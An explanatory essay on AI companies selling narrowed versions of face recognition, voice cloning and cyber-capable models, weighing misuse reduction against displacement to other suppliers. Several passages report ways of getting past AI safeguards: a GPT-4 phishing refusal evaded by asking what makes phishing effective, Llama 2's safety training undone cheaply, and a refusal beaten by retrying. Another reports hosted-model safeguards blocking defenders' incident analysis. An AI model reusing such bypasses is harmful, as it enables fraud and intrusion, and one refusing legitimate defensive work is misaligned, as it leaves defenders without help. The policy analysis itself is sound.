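# When AI companies withhold a general capability and sell a narrow version

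## What companies withhold and what they sell instead

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies decline to sell a general capability and sell a restricted version of it instead. In an early example, Google wrote in December 2018 that its cloud-computing unit had "chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to another program, often on the seller's computers, and get answers back. A general-purpose facial recognition API would let a customer submit a photograph of anyone and learn who it is.

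Near the end of a blog post about its projects in Asia, Google said it would hold off on selling facial recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions", which the post did not list. Kent Walker, the company's senior vice president of global affairs, wrote the post, according to Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges*. He mentioned good uses of the technology, such as finding missing persons, and gave the danger of abuse as the reason to wait. Amazon was then selling its own face recognition service, Rekognition, to police. Civil rights groups and some of Amazon's employees and investors were pressing it to stop, as Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* reported. Less than a year after Walker's post, Google began selling approved media companies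 a tool that recognises only the actors and athletes on a fixed list. Barnes and Schwartz (2019) announced the tool in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*.

A general capability is an open-ended ability that a user can point at any target, such as naming any face or speaking in any person's voice. A narrow version, such as the celebrity tool, is a product that a company builds on the same technology but limits in its functions, customers, permitted uses or form of access. The general capability still exists when a company sells only the narrow version. Often it runs on the company's own servers, behind restrictions that limit how customers can use it.

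### Five ways to narrow a product

A company can limit what the product does. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes Voice Engine, a model that needs only a 15-second recording to produce speech closely resembling the speaker. In November 2023 OpenAI began selling the model with six preset voices based on recordings by professional actors. A software developer could use it to have a blog post read aloud in any of the six. The product had no input for other voices, so OpenAI did not have to trust developers to use only the presets. The seller can lift such a limit at any time, but the customer cannot as long as the model stays on the seller's machines.

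Microsoft, by contrast, limits who can use parts of its face recognition service. Anyone may use the part that detects whether a picture contains a face, but only customers who already work with a Microsoft account team are eligible to match faces. They must register with Microsoft, choose from a list of approved uses and pass a vetting process. This is vetted access, in which a product goes only to customers whom the seller, or a government, has approved. It is only as good as the seller's checks. The seller can tighten or relax those checks at will, but cutting off a customer does not undo what the customer has already done. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced the screening for a service already on the market and gave existing customers a year to apply.

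Other limits exist only in the contract. The terms of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, include a moratorium on police departments using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. Rekognition would work as well for the forbidden search as for the permitted one, and Amazon can't tell from a photograph why somebody wants it matched. A customer can therefore break the moratorium without altering any software, so the limit depends on the customer's promise and on whatever Amazon can learn about the customer's conduct. Amazon can also end the moratorium by editing the terms. The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that do use face comparison in criminal investigations, which suggests that the moratorium on "police departments" leaves some government investigators free to use it.

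With language models, companies often keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and sell access through an API. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recounts how OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it would judge case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been allowed, but OpenAI was keen to stop developers from building an open-ended one. Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself. The company can enforce its rules because it holds the weights, can see what customers send and can block those who break the rules. It can also publish the weights later, but it cannot get them back once it has done so.

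A company can also put a safety classifier in front of the model. This is a separate AI system that checks each request and blocks or reroutes risky ones; some classifiers check the model's answers as well. Shevlane describes the simplest arrangement, in which one model writes text and another classifies it and filters out certain kinds of statement. Amazon's terms allow for automated abuse detection on Bedrock, its service for renting access to many companies' models. Making a classifier stricter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The seller can retrain the classifier, or switch it off for customers it trusts, without changing the underlying model. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

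Companies combine these methods. When OpenAI let outsiders try Voice Engine with voices they chose, it picked a small group of partners, bound them by terms that forbade impersonation without consent, marked the audio in order to trace it, and monitored what the partners did. OpenAI describes the arrangement in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).

Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may do what with a system, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Classifiers and limits on functions, customers and purposes are use controls. Keeping the weights is a modification control, and the other methods depend on it because a customer who holds the model can remove limits the seller built in and ignore those the seller put in writing.

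### How a computer recognises a face

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes a face recognition program as having three parts. A detector finds the face in an image, then crops and resizes it, often to a square as small as 112 pixels on a side. A feature extractor turns those pixels into a list of numbers, called the template. A comparator takes two templates and computes a single number, the similarity score, that measures how alike they are. One way to do this is to treat each template as a point in a space of many dimensions and measure the straight-line distance between the two points.

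The extractor is the difficult part. Today it is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its internal numbers. Developers train it on many labeled photographs of each person. Training continues until two pictures of the same person get a high score despite changes in lighting, pose and age, and pictures of different people get a low one. Each developer uses its own scale for the score, which is not the probability of a match, and in many applications the operator has to choose the threshold above which two faces count as the same.

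The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the comparison. Face verification (one-to-one) checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification (one-to-many) tries to find out who a face belongs to by searching a gallery, a stored collection of templates with names or other details attached.

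The usual way to identify a face is to compare it with each template in the gallery, one at a time, and then sort the scores. Identification therefore uses mostly the same technology as verification, which makes a single one-to-one comparison, and differs mainly in needing a gallery. A customer with unlimited access to verification and a large collection of named photographs could build a one-to-many search. That may be why Microsoft vets buyers of verification as well as identification.

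A large database is little obstacle to facial recognition. The National Academies cite a test in which the leading algorithms of 2023 searched police photographs of 12 million people and found the right person 99.9 percent of the time. One highly accurate algorithm can run a search of that size in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But those photographs were posed and well lit, and accuracy drops sharply without such conditions. None of the algorithms tested in 2023 could recognise one of the Boston Marathon bombers from a blurred, shadowed picture taken from above.

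False matches arise mainly when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery. A high similarity threshold excludes most of them, but police usually search without one. The program then returns the most similar candidates whether or not the right person is among them, and a human examiner has to decide whether any of them is a match.

### How a model copies a voice

Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the standard design. A speaker encoder turns the recording into numbers that characterise the voice, much as a template characterises a face. An acoustic model combines those numbers with a written text and predicts how the speech should sound. A vocoder then turns that prediction into audio.

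Early speech synthesisers joined together recorded fragments of speech, and each new voice required a new database of recordings, whereas recent models need only seconds of audio. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) describes VALL-E, which represents speech as a sequence of discrete codes and predicts them much as a language model predicts words. After training on 60,000 hours of English speech, hundreds of times more than earlier systems used, VALL-E could imitate a speaker who was not in its training data from a three-second recording. Voice Engine instead starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the sound is close to how the speaker would say the text. It needs 15 seconds of audio and a transcript. The system in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) needs a single clip and no transcript.

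Voice clones can deceive listeners. Sun and colleagues report listening tests with clones from a commercial system, in which people took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time.

All these systems take a voice recording as input, so the model that reads a blog post in an actor's voice could read it in a stranger's without retraining. OpenAI's six-voice product was the general model with six recordings already supplied. A company that wants to restrict voice cloning therefore has to control which recordings reach the model, and if it lets customers supply their own, it has to check whether the speaker agreed.

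### Why nobody can recall published weights

Training a model means adjusting numbers, called weights, until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. Face, voice and language models all have weights. However many weights a model has, they can be stored in a file and copied. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model.

In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, examined the effects of publishing a model's weights. People can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, at a small fraction of the cost of building one. They may do so to teach it a neglected language or to remove its safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential data to the developer. But this privacy also hides misuse, because the developer can no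 longer see what users are doing. The developer also can't withdraw the model from them, since deleting the file from a download site does not delete the copies people have already made. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Developers can attach a licence with rules about use, but these are hard to enforce.

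Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. The company loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Safety tests from before the release also lose much of their value, since they apply to the model before anyone modified it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

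Developers are looking for safeguards that keep working after a model is published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes attempts to filter harmful material out of the training data and to make models resist harmful retraining. OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models by retraining them for harmful purposes and reported that the retrained models stayed below its threshold for high capability. It remains uncertain how well such defences would work against real attackers, because researchers lack reliable ways to measure their strength.

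Hosted models can also be tampered with. Users jailbreak them with prompts that get around the safeguards, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But the host can at least detect and stop such attacks.

### Three positions on the practice

Supporters of narrow products believe they reduce misuse. Sceptics expect displacement, where misuse moves to another supplier or method when one closes. A third camp objects to leaving the choice to companies, whatever the effect on misuse. Shevlane acknowledges the concern that structured access centralises power in the hands of developers, and Toh and Jain want regulating bodies to set the terms of access. A person can believe that narrowing works and still not want a company to decide who gets which capabilities.

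People disagree partly about facts, namely how easily somebody refused by one seller can get the same capability elsewhere, how long any difficulty lasts, and how much leakage there is, meaning misuse that still happens through the narrow version. These facts affect what NTIA and others call marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Even with perfect data, people would still disagree about how much legitimate users should have to give up, and whether the seller, a government or somebody else should decide. Those users include small firms that fail a vetting process and researchers whose harmless requests trip a classifier.

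## The case that narrow products reduce misuse

In 2022 Shevlane argued that structured access, which lets people use a trained model without holding its file, was a better way to address AI misuse than choosing which research to publish and which to keep secret. Researchers worried about misuse had until then focused mainly on that choice. Some biological laboratories already provide a kind of structured access. They print DNA to order but keep the machine, so they can screen each order for anything that might help make a weapon.

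Shevlane thinks partial secrecy works badly because technical knowledge can rarely be divided into harmless parts. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code for generating text. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the full system.

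A developer can also build limits into software that runs on the customer's own computer, for example by encrypting the weights or by making the model fail when somebody alters it. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle", though sometimes a necessary one, since a self-driving car can't rely on a constant internet connection. Control is easier in the cloud, where the developer can also offer different customers different levels of access. Capping queries makes it harder to train a copy of the model on its answers. The developer could still provide some of the benefits of open software by vetting and carrying out changes customers ask for, or by running a researcher's analysis on the model and sending back the results.

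Toh and Jain want this kind of access for the most capable systems, with every use traceable to an accountable party. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is more permissive and proposes letting credentialed researchers download some models above a safety threshold, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. That would give up the main advantage Shevlane saw in the cloud, because a recipient could pass the file on.

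### Why more control might mean less misuse

A seller can have all these powers and still prevent very little harm, because the effect of a narrow product also depends on how misusers, customers and rival companies behave.

Many misusers may be opportunists who give up when a crime becomes slow or expensive. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could estimate this effect. The developer estimates the risk without its product, based on how long an attack takes and how many novices are willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk with the product on sale, using tests of how many hours people need to get around the safeguards. The difference between the two estimates is the risk the product adds.

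Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on friction when it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026. It thought that nobody could rule out jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. The argument holds only if impatient people cause much of the harm and their other options are also slow or costly. It is weaker against organised criminals, who may treat a week of work as an ordinary business expense. Some obstacles are too small to matter. As Anderljung and Hazell noted in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

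A seller that knows who its customers are can also check new ones against lists of known scammers and ban those who break the rules. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, suggested that companies could help the police by comparing a criminal's messages with company records of what each user generated.

OpenAI bases much of its cybersecurity policy on users' identity. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives defensive security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests. The same request for code that exploits a flaw may come from a company testing its own server or from somebody trying to break into it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) therefore treats risk as depending on who the user is and how much access they have, as well as on what the model can do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber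 tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift away from restricting what models can do.

Accountability works only if the checks are hard to fool, banned customers can't return under another name, and the seller can connect the harm to the account. A thief who takes over a trusted account also gets its privileges, which is presumably why OpenAI required stronger login security for individuals using its most permissive models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set a June 1 deadline for this requirement.

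Supporters also value the seller's ability to monitor use and make adjustments. A fraud that is hard to spot from one request for a persuasive email may become clear over a long series of them. Anderljung and Hazell expected that judging users by their behaviour over many requests would make filters more precise. They added that the seller should keep the details of its detection methods confidential, because people who know them can evade them, like drivers who slow down only where they know there are speed cameras. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

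The seller can use what it learns from watching customers to write new rules. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked a known jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases. But this works only if the seller can see what customers do, and OpenAI warns that it may limit the use of its permissive models by customers who don't let it keep their data or who reach the models through another company's platform. The harm must also build up slowly enough for a correction to help, since changing the rules afterwards does little good if the first successful misuse is a catastrophe.

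One argument for restricting a model is that even a temporary restriction gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off", even though he had no access himself.

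The extra time helps only if defenders can use it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. It had written in April that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, much longer than the lead it expected to have. A head start of 6 to 12 months could still protect the most important systems if the people who maintain them have access.

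*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes dealing with this problem through "differential access", which means open access for low-risk cyber capabilities, controlled distribution for riskier ones and refusal by default for the most dangerous. It favours defenders in all three cases. A company that shuts out defenders along with attackers may leave the defenders worse off, because attackers can get similar tools elsewhere. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) likewise favours verified access for defenders over a fully closed model, whose benefits would depend on one vendor's private decisions.

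Delaying a product can give people time to prepare for misuse, but it is less clear how far this argument extends beyond software. A company can patch a program, and a bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. But people can't change their faces, so delaying the sale of face identification protects them only until it is sold, unless lawmakers use the time to pass rules.

Finally, a large company's refusal may change what other companies consider acceptable to sell. Anderljung and Hazell wanted a norm that developers release generative models widely only once they have adequate safeguards, such as ways to detect the output. Google's 2018 decision on face recognition could also have set a norm. But a rival may see a refusal as a chance to win customers. An influence on other companies is more plausible where a few companies hold most of the capability, or where a government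 is ready to turn the norm into law.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now reserve their most permissive cyber models for customers they have vetted. They may be following a shared norm or responding separately to the same danger. OpenAI began its programme about two months before Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it was not simply copying Anthropic. The two companies also disagree on how many people to admit. OpenAI announced in April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders, and TechInformed reports that OpenAI has rejected limiting such capabilities to a small number of selected organisations.

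### When a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction that stops some criminals may still do more harm than good if it also stops many honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "misuse-use tradeoff". They divide misuse into stages at which somebody could intervene: a person gets the necessary capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. In a voice-cloning scam, a company could refuse to make the clone, a bank could hold up the suspicious transfer, or police could prosecute the fraudster.

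They generally prefer the later stages. A seller asked how to break into a network often can't tell a criminal from a security professional, but a bank or a court can see what the person did with the answer. Restricting the capability itself is a blunt method, which they consider justified when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and misuse can be restricted without affecting much legitimate use.

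To compare the harm prevented with the benefit lost, they multiply two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (percentage of misuses caught ÷ percentage of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

One sentence in the paper inverts the definition of the Targetedness Ratio, but in the formula and the rest of the argument, a high ratio is good. The value of a use includes its benefits to people other than the user. For example, when academics lose access to a model, society becomes less able to examine that model's faults.

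As a hypothetical example, suppose a voice-cloning service has 1,000 legitimate uses for every fraud, and the average fraud does 200 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.2. A new check stops 60 percent of the frauds and 3 percent of the legitimate uses, which gives a Targetedness Ratio of 20. The product is 4, so the harm the check prevents is four times the benefit it destroys.

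That result holds only if every fraudster who fails the check gives up. If three-quarters of them get an equally good clone from another supplier, the average effect on misuse falls to a quarter and the product falls to 1. The check then does as much harm as good. Legitimate users may find another supplier too, which would reduce the harm to them. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the calculation shows that the case for a restriction can depend heavily on displacement.

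Anderljung and Hazell's clearest case for restriction is toxin design. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that normally penalises toxicity, and made it reward toxicity. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the program had generated more than 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. It is hard to protect people once somebody has released a poison. A developer that hosted such a program could block results above a chosen level of toxicity and set up an approval process for scientists working on countermeasures. Others could still build their own version, because the two researchers had used public data and software, but Anderljung and Hazell thought reducing the number of people able to do harm was worthwhile.

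Anderljung and Hazell expected word filters on image generators to stop more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Such a filter may block an innocent request for a swimmer doing the "breast stroke" and let through a violent scene that the user has described indirectly. Anderljung and Hazell preferred invisible watermarks, which help social media platforms recognise AI images and hardly affect honest users. OpenAI applies the same reasoning when it marks Voice Engine audio.

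### How large a lead the argument needs

This case assumes that the withheld capability is better than what people can get for free. Hazell states this condition in the paper on spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one person. Hazell used OpenAI's models to write such messages for more than 600 British members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent each, and found them realistic. GPT-4 would refuse a plain request for a phishing email, but Hazell got around this by asking the model what makes such emails effective and putting its answer into the next request.

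Hazell still favoured structured access, mainly because a company that hosts a model can trace and ban its users. Hazell thought it unreasonable to expect the approach to stop all phishing, but saw merit in it only as long as the gap between the best closed models and open ones was "non-trivial".

Hazell put no number on "non-trivial", and a general lead over open-weight models may not be enough. An open-weight model from early 2023 wrote an email that looked about as good as one from GPT-3.5, though its output varied more in quality and fell short of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 could already write personalised phishing emails cheaply, so a criminal who needed only that would have lost little by being refused GPT-4, however far ahead it was at other tasks. The lead therefore has to be measured for each kind of misuse, since it can disappear for phishing while remaining large for finding software flaws.

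*Asymmetry by Design* accepts that restrictions can't fully keep adversaries from getting similar capabilities, since adversaries may use open models just behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or develop their own. Once open models match a company's product, it advises the company to consider promoting the product to defenders instead of restricting it, while still watching for misuse where possible.

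## The case that misuse moves to other suppliers

Before launching its celebrity recognition tool in 2019, Google paid BSR, a sustainability and human rights consultancy, to assess the tool's risks. BSR kept editorial control and thought the narrow design gave Google a firm basis for reducing those risks. But BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) also warned that if Google turned some customers away, "other providers without the same controls may step in" and the same abuses might happen anyway.

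Sceptics apply this warning to narrow products in general.

### Routes around a refusal

If one company refuses a customer, the customer can buy from a rival. Clearview AI, for example, sells police the kind of open-ended face search that Google held back. Koebler (2026) wrote in *Surveillance Finds a Way* that "one company's red line is another company's business opportunity". Rivals can also appear quickly. Within months of Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview, the Japanese company Sakana AI said that its Fugu system, which coordinates several AI agents, matched the performance of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, cites Fugu as one reason to doubt that restrictions keep such capabilities from attackers.

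Other misusers don't need a seller, because they can download an open-weight model. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that people had retrained many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. The security start-up Aisle gave cheap open-weight models the code in which Mythos had found some of its best-known flaws. According to R Street, all eight models detected the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and one of them cost only 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments companies charge for). But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, so the test was easier than searching a whole operating system.

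A third party can also add a function that a product's maker left out. Flock, which makes licence-plate cameras, has promised not to add face recognition to them, but Koebler reports that another company, VIDIZMO, offered police a way to run it on Flock's footage. BSR had also worried that media companies could connect Google's celebrity tool to software that recognises objects, actions or speech. A seller has more power over add-ons than over rivals or downloads, because it may be able to block other companies' products from connecting to its own.

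Sometimes the company that withholds the stronger product already sells the substitute. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding agent, carry out cyberattacks using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out complex attacks, even though public attention had focused on Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

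### Who switches

People with the most determination, skill and money are the most likely to take these routes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and is more concerned about highly motivated attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise attributes the risk from the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes expertise.

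A restriction may therefore stop mainly the least dangerous people. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a product. Ninety are opportunists who would each do one unit of harm, and ten are professionals who would each do 50. A restriction makes 80 of the opportunists give up, but only one of the professionals. It stops 81 percent of the misusers but only 22 percent of the harm. A company that judged the restriction by the number of people it turned away would greatly overestimate its effect.

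These numbers are invented, and the result would look much better for a kind of misuse where opportunists do most of the harm. But RAND's experiment suggests that opportunists may also be able to switch once a substitute is as easy to use as Claude Code.

### How restraint could make things worse

Some sceptics go further and argue that withholding a capability can increase harm. A misuser who leaves a hosted model no longer appears in the seller's records, which Hazell valued as a way to trace criminals. People who run a model themselves can also leave out watermarks or, if the developer built them into the weights, retrain the model to remove them. So refusing a fraudster may leave the police and social media platforms with less evidence than keeping the fraudster as a customer.

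Whether total harm rises depends on how many misusers switch to a substitute and how much harm they do with it. If a restriction ends all misuse of one product, a share *s* of the misusers switch, and each of them then does *k* times as much harm as before, total harm rises only if *s* × *k* is greater than 1. If half of them switch, each must do more than twice as much harm as before for the total to rise. *k* is higher if the substitute is unmonitored and lower if it is a weaker model.

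Drug policy offers an example of a safer product that failed to save lives. In August 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin introduced a version that was harder to abuse. Many users switched to heroin, which was cheap, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that the new pill led to one more heroin death for each death from other opioids it prevented, so the total did not fall.

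*The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* followed the same change over a longer period and found a worse result. States where more people had misused OxyContin before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine. The researchers concluded that the new pill had helped illegal drug markets grow, which raised the overall overdose rate. Customers who leave a careful AI company could likewise fund the growth of a less careful one.

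The comparison fits some misusers better than others. People with an addiction have a powerful reason to find a substitute, and a professional fraudster may too, but someone who wants to clone a friend's voice for a prank may just give up. Evans and colleagues also found that heroin deaths grew faster where heroin had been easier to get before the change. They warned that the benefits of the new pill "are easily undone when there are readily-available substitutes" (quoted in Axios, *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses*, 2018). So an AI restriction is most likely to backfire where good open-weight models already exist.

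### Why defenders may lose more than attackers

Advocates of open-weight models add that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. R Street argued this soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. It said attackers could still use open models that were good at finding flaws, while the restrictions kept the best models from "those defenders not lucky enough to be selected". Project Glasswing had by then grown from 50 organisations to 200, but early access had gone mostly to large, well-known companies. R Street thinks defenders would have the advantage if both sides had the same model, because a bank can scan its own source code and close a flaw permanently.

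The following month, companies across the industry endorsed a similar claim. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, when Willison described it in early August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

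Many of the signatories profit when more people run their own models, Nvidia by selling chips and others by renting out computers. The signatories also admit that modified copies of open models are hard to trace. Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models, which are separate from a company's decision to narrow its own product. OpenAI could sign the letter and still reserve its most permissive cyber models for vetted customers.

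The advocates gained a concrete case that July, when a system of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the sellers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argued afterwards that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence rather than a fallback.

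The episode is good evidence that safeguards can shut out a defender at a bad moment, but not that misuse moves to other suppliers. According to ORF Middle East, the intruders were OpenAI models taking part in a test, not criminals whom a seller had turned away. Hugging Face found a substitute, as sceptics expect attackers to do, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

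If both sides can use the same open models, defenders lose more only if a second-best model is a bigger handicap for them than for attackers. It may well be, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find all the serious ones. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated attacks on thousands of targets can be profitable even if few succeed. A model that finds half of the flaws in a bank's software might be enough for a thief, but it would leave the bank vulnerable to attacks on the other half.

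In September 2025 Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned of a similar imbalance in costs. Defenders might not be able to afford to run the best models over everything they have to protect, while attackers could afford to run them on part of it. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (2026) summarises this argument. Wider access alone would not solve the problem, because Withers was concerned with the price of running the models.

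### Replies that depend on facts

Arms sellers have long defended themselves by pointing to other suppliers. In 2014, after Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on protesters, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen (2022), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument": a sale to an oppressive regime is permissible because the regime's victims would have been no better off without the sale.

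Christensen doubts that sellers often know enough to say that a sale makes no difference. The seller would have to know how much other suppliers can deliver, when, and at what price. An additional seller may also drive prices down, which lets the regime buy more. And buyers usually have a reason for choosing one supplier over another, such as quality or cost, so Christensen thinks people should presume that a sale makes a difference until they have evidence that it doesn't. This is awkward for an AI company that advertises its model as the best available, because if the advertising is true, a misuser who can't get the model is left with worse ones.

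The evidence on AI substitutes is mixed. R Street itself cites a gap on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent, and Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that anyone could use, scored 66.6 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. But substitutes are not always more expensive or harder to use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that open-weight models had matched the cyber performance of leading models from four months earlier at a fraction of the cost. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but researchers got past the refusal by trying again.

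Even when good substitutes exist, a restriction reduces misuse if only some of the misusers switch to them. If 60 of 100 equally harmful fraudsters switch suppliers and do as much damage as before, while the other 40 stop, total damage falls by 40 percent. The 60 would have to do two-thirds more damage than before to cancel that benefit.

A refusal may also influence other people. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. By refusing, the scientist could make such work slightly less respectable and criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects like these sometimes feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls this a spiral and admits that it is hard to predict when one will start. A refusal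 by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, though an obscure scientist might influence nobody. Google is closer to Russell's position, but fame doesn't guarantee that competitors will follow.

### Replies that depend on ethics

Even if the sceptics are right that a refusal would change nothing, many people would still reject "someone else will do it" as a defence, because it would excuse almost any seller. Glover notes that there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. These examples show that the argument justifies far more than its users would like, but they don't show where it goes wrong. Glover, who judges actions by their consequences, found the argument very hard to refute except by pointing to side effects.

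One answer is that people are responsible for what they do themselves, and not only for how things turn out. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives and can save nineteen of them by shooting one. A traveller who refuses kills no one, but nineteen people die who could have been saved.

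Christensen discusses a variation by Victor Tadros in which only the traveller benefits. A soldier is going to kill one villager. If the traveller does it instead, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager dies either way, yet it seems clearly wrong for the traveller to accept. A company that knowingly sells to a fraudster because a rival would do so is in a similar position, since the company gains and the victims don't. Christensen distinguishes the traveller, who has to intend the death to get the reward, from an arms exporter, who makes the same profit even if nobody ever fires the weapons. But the exporter still treats the victims' vulnerability as an opportunity for gain, unlike a funeral director, who earns money by easing other people's misfortune.

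Christensen's main reply is that a sale can insult the victims by suggesting that their interests don't count. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen argues that each country that offers to fill an order for weapons adds a further insult, even though only one can fill it. On this view, the total harm grows with the number of countries willing to sell, even if the weapons would do the same harm whoever sold them.

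These replies apply less well to a product with many honest customers. Christensen assumes for the sake of argument that the arms sales do no good that could outweigh the harm. A voice-cloning company can point to the benefits for its legitimate users, so it doesn't need the inconsequence argument to justify selling to them. The ethical replies are strongest against a seller who knows, or could easily find out, that a particular customer means to do harm, and they help much less in deciding whether to withhold a useful capability from everyone to stop a few people from misusing it.

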